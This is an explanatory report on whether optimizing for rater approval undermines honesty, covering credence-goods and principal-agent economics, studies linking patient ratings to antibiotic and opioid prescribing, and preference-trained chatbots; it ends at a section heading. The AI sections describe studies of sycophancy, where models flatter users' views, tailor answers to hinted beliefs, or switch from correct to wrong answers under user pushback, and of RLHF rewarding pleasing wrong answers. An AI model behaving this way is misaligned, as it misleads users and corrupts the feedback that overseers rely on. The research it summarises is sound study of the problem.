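# Does optimizing for rater approval trade off against honesty? Evidence from advice markets and preference-trained AI

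## Why approval and accurate advice can come apart

Many people who give advice for a living depend on the approval of those they advise. Hospitals survey their patients, universities survey their students, and companies choose their own auditors. Firms that build AI chatbots ask people which answers they prefer. This is sensible because people who receive a service usually know something about its quality. But people can like an answer that is wrong, and an adviser who earns more by pleasing them may come to favour the answers they like over accurate ones. Economists have studied versions of this problem since the 1970s, and AI researchers have recently encountered it when training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

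A patient with a cold may ask a doctor for antibiotics. Viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria, so the drug will not help. The doctor can explain this and risk disappointing the patient, or write the prescription and please them. The patient will be well in a week either way. A patient who was given antibiotics will probably credit them and think well of the doctor, and will not be able to discover the mistake from their own experience.

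The doctor here is the adviser, meaning any person, firm or model that provides advice, diagnoses, forecasts, teaching or reports. The patient is the rater, whose approval counts towards the adviser's reward. In other settings the rater is a client, a student, an employer, a paid annotator or a chatbot user. The approval signal is the recorded judgement that affects the reward, such as a star rating, a survey score, a renewed contract or a thumbs-up.

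### Manner, accuracy and honesty

A doctor can please a patient with a cold by being kind while refusing to prescribe antibiotics, and the kindness does no harm. A doctor who prescribes them because he believes they cure colds gives inaccurate but honest advice. A doctor who knows they won't help but tells the patient they will is dishonest. Patients may give all three doctors the same survey score.

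Researchers have begun to measure a chatbot's manner separately from the substance of its answers. They call a model sycophantic when it endorses or flatters a user's stated view where the facts or sound judgement do not support it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four chatbot personas, two of which were instructed to be sycophantic. The sycophantic personas validated users and used indirect language more often than the objective and baseline personas did. Stronger sycophantic instructions mainly changed how readily the model accepted users' assumptions, and had less effect on how often it validated users. Existing benchmarks also measure different behaviours. Among those that *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews, one records how quickly a model changes position under sustained pressure, while another measures excessive validation of a user's desired self-image,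 which a model could offer without stating anything false.

Dishonesty is harder to establish than error because it depends on what the adviser believes. A practical test is whether the adviser says something different to another audience, or when the rater's wishes are hidden. A doctor who tells colleagues that antibiotics are useless for colds but tells patients the opposite is knowingly misleading the patients. If the doctor's advice changes according to whether the patient has mentioned antibiotics, that is also a reason to suspect dishonesty.

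Anyone can run this test on a chatbot by asking the same question twice and hinting at a different belief each time. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, illustrate this with two conversations about intermittent fasting. A user who hints that fasting works is told that the evidence is encouraging, while a user who hints that it is a fad is told that the case looks weak. They formally define an answer as sycophantic if it is closer to what the user already believed than the model's own best estimate is. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies a related test to factual questions. The user objects to the model's answer, and the researchers count how often the model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one, which they call regressive sycophancy.

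The separate term "progressive sycophancy" covers changes from a wrong answer to a right one. An objection may contain information, so a good adviser will sometimes change an answer in response. Two audiences may also need different advice. A changed answer is therefore evidence of knowing distortion only when neither the facts nor the audience's needs have changed. Checking for changed answers also doesn't detect sincere error. If an employer promotes only the most cheerful forecasters, the department's forecasts will get worse even though everyone there believes what they write.

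### Services the buyer cannot judge

The patient with the cold has bought what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after receiving it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* to extend an older classification. A shopper can judge a search good, such as a chair, before paying for it, and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, after trying it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) note that with credence goods, the expert often still knows more than the buyer after the purchase.

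Car repair is a standard example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that the driver can observe only whether the car now works. If it still fails, the mechanic did too little, but if it runs, the driver cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or only a small adjustment, and may not even know which of the two the mechanic carried out. Customers therefore notice too little work more easily than too much, and a needless antibiotic is the kind of error they miss. A customer who can make the diagnosis himself may have no credence problem.

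Dulleck and Kerschbamer also relay a Swiss finding that comes close to testing whether surgeons advise a different audience differently. The average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The gap is suggestive, but it does not show what the surgeons believed. Doctors' families may differ in their health or their willingness to have surgery, and they can more easily question a recommendation. Operations also bring in fees, so the figure cannot isolate the effect of wanting to please the patient.

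Economic theory gives only conditional support to the idea that competition drives out bad experts. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market induces honest service if customers are alike, if taking a diagnosis elsewhere for treatment is impractical, and if customers can either verify what treatment they received or hold the expert liable for doing too little. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) find no equilibrium free of fraud when customers cannot assess the service they need before or after buying it and differ in their search costs.

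### Paying for the part of the job that shows

An adviser who is rewarded for approval is rewarded for only one part of the job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyzed how rewarding one part of a job affects the rest. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing because the tests measure only basic skills.

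In the model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one she cannot. His wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. Effort is burdensome to him, and an hour on one task makes a further hour on the other more so. When the employer raises the bonus, the worker puts more effort into the measured task. Time on the unmeasured task now costs him more in lost bonus, so he does less of it, even without any bad faith.

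The size of the best bonus depends on how strongly the tasks compete. The numerator of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises with effort on it. The subtracted term, which a theory with only one task would lack, is the harm from diverted effort. If it exceeds B₁, the employer does best to discourage the measured task. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative, so the term adds to B₁ and strengthens the case for a bonus. This can happen with advice, since a doctor who listens carefully may both please the patient and reach a better diagnosis.

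Holmstrom and Milgrom take an extreme case, a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or "helpful advice". Suppose the builder will willingly work a certain number of hours without a bonus, finds an hour of work equally burdensome whichever task he does, and produces a worthless job if he ignores the unmeasured part. With no bonus, he does not mind how he divides his hours and will follow the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes him put all his effort into finishing on time, and the job is worth nothing. A penalty on punctuality makes him neglect the schedule. A fixed wage is therefore best, even for a builder who does not mind risk.

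Real tasks rarely compete so completely, and the paper also describes ways around the problem. An employer can monitor quality as well as output, as factories that pay by the piece often do, or assign measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

Incentive pay can work very well when a single measure covers nearly the whole job. Prendergast (1999), in *Paying for performance*, cites Safelite, an American company that fits car windscreens, where productivity rose by about 35 per cent within 18 months of switching from salaries to piece rates. But when AT&T rewarded programmers for lines of code, their programs grew much longer than necessary. Prendergast mentions that commentators wanted firms to tie pay to measures such as customer satisfaction surveys. By his reasoning, the value of such a survey depends on how much of the work the customer can see.

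### Reporting what the boss already thinks

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model explains why an adviser might neglect part of the job, as when a doctor works on his bedside manner and skimps on the diagnosis. It does not directly explain why an adviser who has done the work would misreport the result. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains that, and the Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* describes the mechanism in plain terms.

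A boss needs to know a number, such as the best setting for a machine. An employee can study the problem, and the harder he works, the more precise his estimate becomes. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. Because nobody will ever learn the true number, she can only pay him more the closer his estimate is to hers. This works up to a point, because both estimates tend to fall around the truth, so a diligent employee will on average land nearer to her figure than a lazy one.

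But the employee can also earn the bonus by working out what the boss already thinks. Suppose his analysis gives 100, and a remark at lunch suggests that she has about 80 in mind. An honest adviser might lower his estimate a little, since her opinion is also evidence about the machine. To earn the most, he would lower it further, because his pay depends on matching her figure, including its errors. If he knew her figure was 80, he would report 80 and have no reason to do the analysis.

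Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to keep its workers honest by giving up incentive pay, which resembles the builder's fixed wage. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a suitably designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. Evaluating people therefore need not create the conflict, which comes from particular ways of paying them.

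Overcoming Bias points out that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide her opinion until the employee has reported, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions known. It suggests that they do so because their own bosses judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. Customers have simpler motives but reveal what they want just as freely, as when a patient asks for antibiotics before the examination begins.

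### How much checking would be enough

In both models, the rater cannot observe whether the adviser's answer is right. A simple example gives a rough idea of how often someone would have to check for true answers to score higher. Suppose a pleasing wrong answer scores 1 if unchecked and 0 if checked. An unwelcome true answer scores 0.6 if unchecked, because it disappoints, and 1 if a check confirms it. If a share p of answers is checked at random, the pleasing answer averages 1 − p and the true one averages 0.6 + 0.4p. The true answer therefore scores higher on average when more than 2/7 of answers, about 29%, are checked.

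| Share of answers checked | Pleasing wrong answer | Unwelcome true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| about 29% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The pleasing answer scores higher on average when p, the chance that somebody checks, is below 0.4 divided by 1.4, or about 29 per cent. The 0.4 is how much the true answer loses by being unwelcome when nobody checks. The 1.4 is that 0.4 plus the 1 point by which the true answer outscores the pleasing one when somebody does. These scores are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If a tactful adviser delivers the bad news well enough to score 0.9 unchecked, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent. If instead forgiving raters still give a pleasing answer 0.5 after finding it wrong, the threshold rises to about 44 per cent.

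The illustration predicts no conflict between approval and accuracy when answers are easy to check, as with a forecast of tomorrow's weather. Once checks fall below the threshold, the pleasing answer's advantage grows as they become rarer, reaching 0.4 points per answer when there are none. Credence goods are towards that end of the range. The arithmetic assumes that users check both kinds of answer equally often, whereas Cheng and Reshidi model users who check surprising answers more often.

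### Preference training in outline

AI developers use preference training to make a chatbot's answers more appealing to people. They start with a language model that can already write fluent answers. Human raters choose which of two answers to the same question they prefer, and the developers use many of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much raters would like any given answer. The developers then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers score higher. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model plays the role of the adviser. High scores will tend to go to correct answers if the raters could tell which answers were correct and preferred those. Otherwise, a wrong answer that raters like can score higher than a correct one they dislike.

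## Doctors rated by patients: antibiotics, refused requests and mortality

Many telemedicine services ask patients to rate the doctor after each visit, so researchers can compare ratings with prescriptions. Martinez and colleagues (2018), at the Cleveland Clinic, did this for 8,437 visits to 85 doctors on one American service. All the patients had respiratory infections, which rarely need antibiotics. According to HealthExec's *RTI patients prescribed antibiotics during virtual visits more satisfied than others*, 66.1 per cent still received an antibiotic, 15.5 per cent another drug and 18.3 per cent no prescription. Of the patients who got no prescription, 72.5 per cent gave five stars, compared with 86 per cent of those who got another drug and 90.9 per cent of those who got an antibiotic.

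Most of that difference came with getting any drug. Patients who received something other than an antibiotic gave five stars 13.5 percentage points more often than patients who received nothing, and an antibiotic added another 4.9 points. Martinez and colleagues suggested that doctors might keep their ratings up by prescribing other medicines, but that services might also need incentives against antibiotics. In a study of more than 12,000 children's visits, described in CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019), doctors who prescribed antibiotics were also more than three times as likely to receive five stars.

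Doctors may prescribe antibiotics to save time as well as to earn good ratings. A companion study, summarized in I.M. Matters' *Shorter telemedicine visits for respiratory tract infections associated with antibiotic prescribing* (2018), found that visits took longer when doctors prescribed another drug than when they prescribed an antibiotic or nothing. Because antibiotics were both the best-rated option and a quick one, the prescribing rate alone cannot separate the two motives.

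### Guessing what the patient wants

A doctor who wants to please a patient must first work out what the patient wants. Coenen, Francis and colleagues (2013), in *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, studied 2,690 adults who saw a doctor or nurse about a cough in 13 European countries. About 41 per cent of the patients said afterwards that they had hoped for antibiotics, but only 10 per cent had asked for them. The clinicians recognized about half of the patients who had hoped for antibiotics. About a third of the patients they thought wanted antibiotics had not hoped for them.

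After adjustment for symptoms, age and other illnesses, the odds of an antibiotic prescription were about 12 times higher when the clinician believed the patient wanted one, and about 2.5 times higher when the patient actually hoped for one. Yet patients who hoped for antibiotics were no sicker than the others, and they recovered at about the same speed whether or not they took them.

Two patients with the same recorded symptoms were therefore likely to get different treatment if the clinician thought only one of them wanted antibiotics. Doctors who knew an antibiotic was unnecessary but prescribed it because the patient wanted it would produce this pattern. But the clinicians reported their impression of what the patient wanted along with the treatment, and some who had prescribed an antibiotic may have decided afterwards that the patient wanted it. Experiments avoid this problem by controlling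 who makes a request. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) cites a randomized trial on advertised antidepressants as evidence that patients' requests strongly influence what doctors prescribe.

Nearly all the patients with coughs were satisfied. Coenen and colleagues found that patients who did not get antibiotics were less satisfied only if they had hoped for them. A needless prescription for a patient who had not hoped for one would therefore probably not have increased that patient's approval of the doctor.

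### What a refusal costs

Jerant, Fenton and colleagues (2018) studied refusals directly in *Association of Clinician Denial of Patient Requests With Patient Satisfaction*. They surveyed patients after 1,319 visits to 56 clinicians at a family medicine clinic in California. Patients made at least one request in about two thirds of the visits, and clinicians granted about 85 per cent of the requests. The researchers compared patients who had a request refused with patients who had the same kind of request granted.

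| Request refused | Difference in satisfaction, in percentile points |
|---|---|
| New medicine, other than pain relief or antibiotics | −20 |
| Referral to a specialist | −20 |
| Pain medicine | −11 |
| Laboratory test | −9 |

A fall of 20 percentile points would move a patient from the middle of the ranking to below 70 per cent of the others. Satisfaction scores bunch near the top of the scale, so a slightly less favourable answer to one question can move a patient down many places, even if the patient was not angry. Some of the refused requests may also have been reasonable, in which case the patient was right to give the clinician a lower score.

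In hospitals, too, disagreement between doctors and patients is associated with lower satisfaction. *Occurrence of sensitive topics during ward round* found that, among patients with whom a sensitive topic had come up, doctors had disagreed with 16.1 per cent of the less satisfied patients and 6.6 per cent of the rest. The disagreement may have caused the dissatisfaction, or dissatisfied patients may have been more likely to argue.

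Some health plans use patient satisfaction surveys to set doctors' pay, which gives doctors a reason to care about their ratings. Fenton and colleagues cite a study in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to provide optional services, such as advanced scans for recent back pain. Critics of hospital surveys that asked about pain control similarly worried that the surveys would encourage doctors to prescribe opioids. The pay study is more direct evidence about incentives than the star ratings are, but doctors who accept such pay schemes may differ from other doctors in other ways.

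### A service that trained its doctors to say no

Refusals lower ratings much less at Included Health, an American telemedicine company that trains its doctors and nurse practitioners to avoid unnecessary antibiotics. New recruits take an online course that uses role play to teach them how to discuss the decision with patients. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 47,695 rated visits there by adults with bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection such as a cold. Only 14.8 per cent of the visits ended with an antibiotic.

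| | Martinez and colleagues (2013–2016) | Kambam and colleagues (2021–2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Visits ending in an antibiotic | 66.1% | 14.8% |
| Five stars after no prescription | 72.5% | 92.4% |
| Five stars after another drug | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| Five stars after an antibiotic | 90.9% | 97.7% |
| Gap between antibiotic and no prescription | 18.4 points | 5.3 points |
| Odds ratio before adjustment | 3.8 | 3.4 |

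The gap in five-star ratings was less than a third as large at Included Health, but the odds ratios in the bottom row are nearly the same. The odds of a five-star rating are the number of visits that received five stars divided by the number that did not. At Included Health, 6,908 visits with an antibiotic received five stars and 166 did not, so the odds were about 42 to 1. Without a prescription, 10,138 did and 829 did not, or about 12 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.4. When almost everyone gives five stars, the odds depend mostly on the few lower ratings. Cutting their share from 7.6 to 2.3 per cent more than triples the odds, even though it changes only about one rating in twenty.

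The odds ratio of 3.4 partly reflects differences between the visits. For example, patients with bronchitis received antibiotics three times as often as patients with upper respiratory infections, and also tended to give higher ratings. Adjusting for diagnosis, length of visit and other characteristics lowered the odds ratio to 2.56. If 92.4 per cent of patients give five stars without a prescription, an odds ratio of 2.56 means that about 97 per cent do with one.

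Kambam and colleagues question whether a gap this small is meaningful. That depends partly on how an employer uses the ratings. Their counts give an average of 4.97 stars after an antibiotic and 4.83 after no prescription, a difference a manager might ignore. But one-star ratings followed 2.4 per cent of visits without a prescription and only 0.1 per cent of visits with an antibiotic, so a doctor who has to answer for every one-star rating would have good reason to notice the difference.

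The training may not explain the smaller gap, because patients and doctors were not randomly assigned to the two services. The patients also had different illnesses. In the companion study of visits from 2013 to 2016, 49 per cent of patients had sinusitis, according to HealthDay (2018). Kambam and colleagues excluded sinusitis, for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate, so their patients may have expected antibiotics less often. Those patients also used telemedicine several years later, when a wider range of people did.

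Leaving out sinusitis can also hide antibiotics prescribed for colds, because a doctor who wants to prescribe one can record the cold as sinusitis, which excludes the visit from the figures. Kambam and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check for this. They also had no group of untrained doctors at Included Health to compare with the trained ones.

Even within one service, the patients who got antibiotics may have differed from those who did not. If doctors gave in to the most insistent patients, the people they refused were the ones who minded least, and the gap in ratings would understate how much refusing an insistent patient lowers a doctor's rating. The gap would overstate that effect if the patients who did not get antibiotics were harder to please for some other reason.

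At Included Health, more than nine in ten patients who left without a prescription gave five stars. Even without a comparison, this shows that a service can refuse most patients antibiotics and keep its ratings high. The doctors didn't need long conversations to do this. Visits without a prescription averaged 8.4 minutes, about a minute less than visits with one.

### Satisfaction and mortality

A needless antibiotic usually does little harm to the patient who takes it, but some researchers suspect that the wider habit of pleasing patients is more harmful. The best-known evidence comes from Fenton and colleagues, who used a yearly survey of American households. Patients reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined these answers into one score and followed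 36,428 people for an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 died.

The most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26 per cent higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 53 per cent), after adjustment for age, income, health, earlier use of care and other differences. The most satisfied patients also had about 9 per cent higher health spending the following year and were more likely to stay in hospital. Fenton and colleagues suggested that doctors might be pleasing patients with optional treatments that carry risks, such as drugs or operations.

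Their data only loosely support that explanation. Risk did not rise steadily with satisfaction: the two middle quarters had risks just 8 and 2 per cent above the least satisfied quarter, and neither difference was statistically significant. None of the five questions was about whether the doctor had granted a request. The study also compared patients by how satisfied they were, whereas a test of incentives would compare doctors by how much they had to gain from high ratings.

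The larger difficulty is confounding. A third factor, such as age, can raise both satisfaction and the risk of death even if neither affects the other. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), a larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, used the same household survey to study 92,952 people, of whom 907 died within two years. About 1.1 per cent of the most satisfied quarter died, compared with 0.9 per cent of everyone else, but the most satisfied were also about four years older on average. When the researchers adjusted for age and other social characteristics, the association disappeared.

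The association between satisfaction and mortality reappeared when Jerant and colleagues also adjusted for self-reported health. Among people who reported similar health, the most satisfied quarter had 57 per cent higher odds of dying than the least satisfied quarter. Further adjustment for smoking, chronic illnesses and use of medical care left the figure almost unchanged, at 59 per cent. Critics of the 2012 study had suggested that satisfied patients were sicker. Jerant and colleagues reply that satisfied patients reported better health, and that adjusting for health strengthened the association.

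That reply relies on people's own reports of their health, and a cheerful person may rate both their doctor and their health highly. If two patients both report good health, the more optimistic one may well be sicker, and will probably also be more satisfied with the doctor. Comparing people who report the same health would then match satisfied patients with dissatisfied ones who were really healthier. More of the satisfied patients would die, even if their doctors had treated everyone identically. Adjusting for chronic illnesses and hospital stays should have removed some of this bias, but it did not shrink the association, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

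The association also appeared only in women. The researchers had not predicted this and found it after testing several characteristics, including age, race, education and income. They suggest that women may receive more unnecessary care, but a difference found this way can easily be due to chance.

Another way to test the theory is to look at what people died of. Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, used household survey data from the same years as Fenton and colleagues. They separated deaths that good medical care can prevent from deaths that it cannot. Better experiences of care were associated with more deaths that care cannot prevent, but had no significant association with preventable deaths. If satisfied patients were dying because their doctors neglected good medicine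 to please them, one would expect the opposite pattern. The test is less informative about overtreatment, because a death from the side effects of a needless drug may not count as preventable.

Of the five questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly associated with mortality, and doctors may spend more time with people who are seriously ill. More than half of the patients moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year, so a single survey is a poor record of the care someone received over several years.

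Ratings also depend on the patient's temperament. In *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction*, Ruhnke, Tak and Meltzer (2020) surveyed 13,902 hospital patients and found that those who preferred to leave decisions to their doctor were more satisfied. These patients may also accept more treatment, which could link satisfaction to treatment even if no doctor was trying to win approval.

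### Better experience and better care

In contrast to the mortality studies, a literature review by Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, reports that patients with better experiences are more likely to follow recommended treatment. Better experiences are also associated with better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals. Ron Hays, who co-wrote the review, states in a presentation that improving patient experience does not lead to inappropriate care or reduce clinical quality.

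The studies that Fenton and colleagues cite are less encouraging. In one group of vulnerable older patients, satisfaction was not associated with the technical quality of care, and other research found little or no correlation between satisfaction and standard quality measures for health plans. Much of the disagreement may come from what the surveys measure, since patients can judge a doctor's explanations better than their own need for treatment.

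The antibiotic studies can therefore be consistent with the favourable review. A doctor who earns good ratings by listening carefully can still raise them slightly by prescribing an unnecessary drug. The favourable correlations show how patient experience and quality of care vary together under existing conditions, but not how doctors would respond if more of their pay depended on ratings.

### Making doctors answer to colleagues

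In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested ways to reduce needless antibiotic prescribing. Their 18-month trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. All the clinicians received some education about antibiotics, and the researchers randomly assigned practices to receive none, some or all of three interventions.

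In the written justification group, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for an infection that did not call for one saw a prompt to explain why. Their explanation went into the patient's medical record. If they wrote nothing, the record stated that there was no justification. In the peer comparison group, clinicians received regular emails comparing their rate of needless prescribing with that of the "top performers", the colleagues with the lowest rates. The remaining intervention was a computer prompt that listed other treatments.

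| Group | Needless antibiotic rate at start | Rate after 18 months | Extra fall compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | — |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points, not statistically significant |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

The control practices improved by 11 points without the prompts, perhaps because their clinicians had received the same education and knew that researchers were watching. The justification group improved by 18 points, so the estimated effect of the prompts is the 7-point difference.

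The prompts to justify a prescription contained no new medical facts, so many clinicians probably already knew, or could easily have worked out, that the antibiotic was unnecessary. This is some of the stronger evidence that doctors know better when they overprescribe, although having to write a justification may also have made clinicians who prescribed out of habit stop and think. It doesn't show why they overprescribed, which could have been to please patients or save time, among other reasons.

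Both successful interventions left the reward for pleasing patients in place but gave clinicians a second audience, their colleagues, who could recognize an unnecessary antibiotic when most patients could not. The trial measured prescriptions but not patient ratings, so it doesn't show whether prescribing fewer antibiotics lowered the clinicians' ratings.

A year after the interventions ended, the rate of needless prescribing had risen from about 6 per cent to 10 per cent in the justification group and from about 5 per cent to 6 per cent in the peer comparison group, while the control group's rate had fallen from 14 per cent to 12 per cent, according to the USC Schaeffer Center. Northwestern Medicine reports that only the peer comparison group still did significantly better, in statistical terms, than the controls. The researchers suggested that clinicians who had received the peer comparison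 emails may have come to think of careful prescribing as part of who they were. The clinicians in the justification group had relied on a prompt that was no longer there.

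## Hospital pay, pain surveys and opioids

Since 2012 Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, has based part of most hospitals' pay on a survey of their patients. For the first five years, the answers used to set pay included some about pain. Opioids such as oxycodone relieve pain but are highly addictive, and more than 14,000 Americans died from overdoses of prescription painkillers in 2014, according to KFF Health News' *Doctors Wrestle With Mixed Messages When Deciding Whether To Prescribe Painkillers*. Many doctors, hospital groups and politicians came to believe that Medicare was encouraging hospitals to overprescribe opioids. This was plausible because patients tend to give lower ratings when a doctor refuses them pain medicine or antibiotics. The government responded by changing the payment rules, although nobody had shown that the survey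 affected prescribing. The evidence on that is still mixed.

### How much money depended on pain

The survey, HCAHPS (Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems), goes to a random sample of adult patients between two days and six weeks after they leave hospital. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, described the pain questions in a 2016 webinar, *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse*. The first asked whether the patient had needed medicine for pain, and 73 per cent said yes. Those patients then reported, from "never" to "always", how often their pain was "well controlled" and how often staff did "everything they could to help you with your pain".

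CMS pointed out that the questions did not mention opioids or favour drugs over other treatments. But a patient who has just said they needed medicine may well judge the staff's efforts by whether they got it.

Medicare withholds a small percentage of hospitals' regular payments and redistributes the money according to their performance. In the 2016 fiscal year it withheld 1.75 per cent. The survey made up 25 per cent of a hospital's performance score, and pain was one of eight equally weighted parts of the survey result. CMS multiplied these figures to find the share of pay that depended on pain:

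1/8 × 25% × 1.75% ≈ 0.055%

A hospital that received $100 million a year in these payments therefore had about $55,000 at stake. *Moneyball in Medicare* (Norton, Lawton and Li, 2020) notes that hospitals often improve more when the incentive is larger, so an incentive this small would probably have a weak effect.

An individual doctor could have more to lose. CMS designed HCAHPS to compare hospitals and strongly opposed using it to judge individual staff, partly because too few of any one doctor's patients answer the survey. But hospitals can match the answers with their own records, and CMS could not stop them. Steve Diaz, chief medical officer of a Maine hospital, told KFF Health News that hospitals quite often based part of doctors' pay on patient ratings.

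### What clinicians said

Diaz, who also practised emergency medicine, imagined a doctor's thoughts when a patient complains of pain: "I'm being graded on this. I'll give this patient something". He believed that the decision was subconscious and that no doctor would openly admit to it. KFF Health News also cites a 2014 survey of about 150 doctors in which almost half said that pressure for better scores encouraged them to give unnecessary or inappropriate treatment, including strong painkillers. Those doctors admitted that they sometimes knew the treatment wasn't justified, but the figure covers other treatments too, so it doesn't show how many overprescribed opioids.

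For *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic* (2020), Mazurenko, Andraka-Christou and colleagues interviewed 23 doctors and nurses at six hospitals in the American Midwest. Most thought hospitals were contributing to the epidemic, and several blamed Medicare's payment policy. One nurse described patients who kept returning to the emergency room, and said that for the sake of satisfaction scores "we give in and we just keep giving them pain medicine".

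HCAHPS surveys only patients who stay in hospital for at least one night, so patients who went home from the emergency room with a prescription could not have affected the score Medicare used. Hospitals may have surveyed those patients separately.

The clinicians also described pressures unrelated to patient ratings. They mentioned ready-made orders for pain drugs after surgery and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and had introduced standards for treating pain in 2001. One doctor said he and his colleagues tended to give patients a 30-day supply so that they would not run out and come back within a month, which would count against the hospital as a readmission.

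Medicare's payments also came too late to have started the epidemic. Opioid prescriptions had been rising since the early 1990s. CMS began collecting survey answers in 2006 and tied them to pay in 2012, around the time prescriptions peaked. CMS used this timeline to defend its programme. The payments could still have kept prescribing higher than it would otherwise have been.

### Did hospitals that prescribed more score higher?

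If opioids raise pain scores, hospitals that prescribe more of them should tend to score higher. Lee, Hu and Brummett (2017), in *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing and the Pain Scores*, tested this at 47 hospitals in Michigan. They used insurance claims for more than 31,000 surgical patients to calculate the average quantity of opioids each hospital's patients collected in the 30 days after going home. They divided the hospitals into fifths.

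The journal AJMC reports the quantities in oral morphine equivalents, which convert doses of different opioids into the dose of morphine with the same strength. Hospitals in the lowest fifth averaged less than 356 milligrams per patient, or about 47 five-milligram oxycodone tablets. Those in the highest fifth averaged more than 465 milligrams, or about 62 tablets. Yet 69.5 per cent of patients in the lowest fifth and 69.1 per cent in the highest said their pain was always well controlled. After adjusting for differences between patients, including their earlier use of opioids, the study found no association between the quantity of opioids and reported pain control.

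The survey covered pain during the hospital stay, but Lee and colleagues counted opioids that patients took at home. Those opioids might still affect the answers, because patients often complete the survey while they have a prescription (ECRI, 2017). However, the study cannot show whether giving patients more opioids in the hospital raises scores. The prescriptions also came from surgical patients with one insurer, while the scores included medical and maternity patients.

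Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016) did find an association, in a much larger sample of Medicare patients. They counted how often patients made a new insurance claim for opioids within seven days of leaving hospital.

| | Lee and colleagues | Jena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 47 | 2,512 |
| Sample | More than 31,000 surgical patients | 623,957 hospital stays |
| Measure of prescribing | Average quantity of opioids per patient | Share of stays followed by a new opioid claim |
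| Link with pain scores | None found | Share 0.89 percentage points higher at hospitals with high pain scores |

The last row compares high-scoring hospitals, at the 75th percentile for pain scores, with those at the 25th. About 15 per cent of stays led to a new claim, so the difference is about 6 per cent in relative terms. An association that small would be hard to detect in 47 hospitals, so the results do not necessarily conflict. Prescribing ranged from 12.3 to 17.4 per cent across the middle half of hospitals, so most of the variation must have had other causes.

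The association could also arise even if no one prescribed opioids to raise a score, because staff who take pain seriously may both control it better and send more patients home with opioids.

Hospitals that deliberately cut their prescribing provide a more direct test. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* describes a hospital that cut the average prescription after keyhole hip surgery by more than half, from the equivalent of about 33 oxycodone tablets to about 14. Patients rated their pain control 4.78 out of 5 on average before the change and 4.76 after it, though only 25 patients gave ratings afterwards.

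Attempts to reduce opioid prescribing in emergency departments had similar results. *Evaluation of Interventions to Reduce Opioid Prescribing* found four studies that measured patient satisfaction. Two reported no effect, and one reported a rise from 52 to 61 per cent. In the fourth, only 1.9 per cent of patients answered the survey.

A study of surgical patients in 25 countries, *Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge*, found the same median satisfaction with pain treatment, 90 out of 100, whether or not patients went home with opioids. But the patients with opioids spent more time in severe pain. Doctors had probably given opioids to the patients in the most pain, who might have been less satisfied without them.

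### How hospitals responded to the payments

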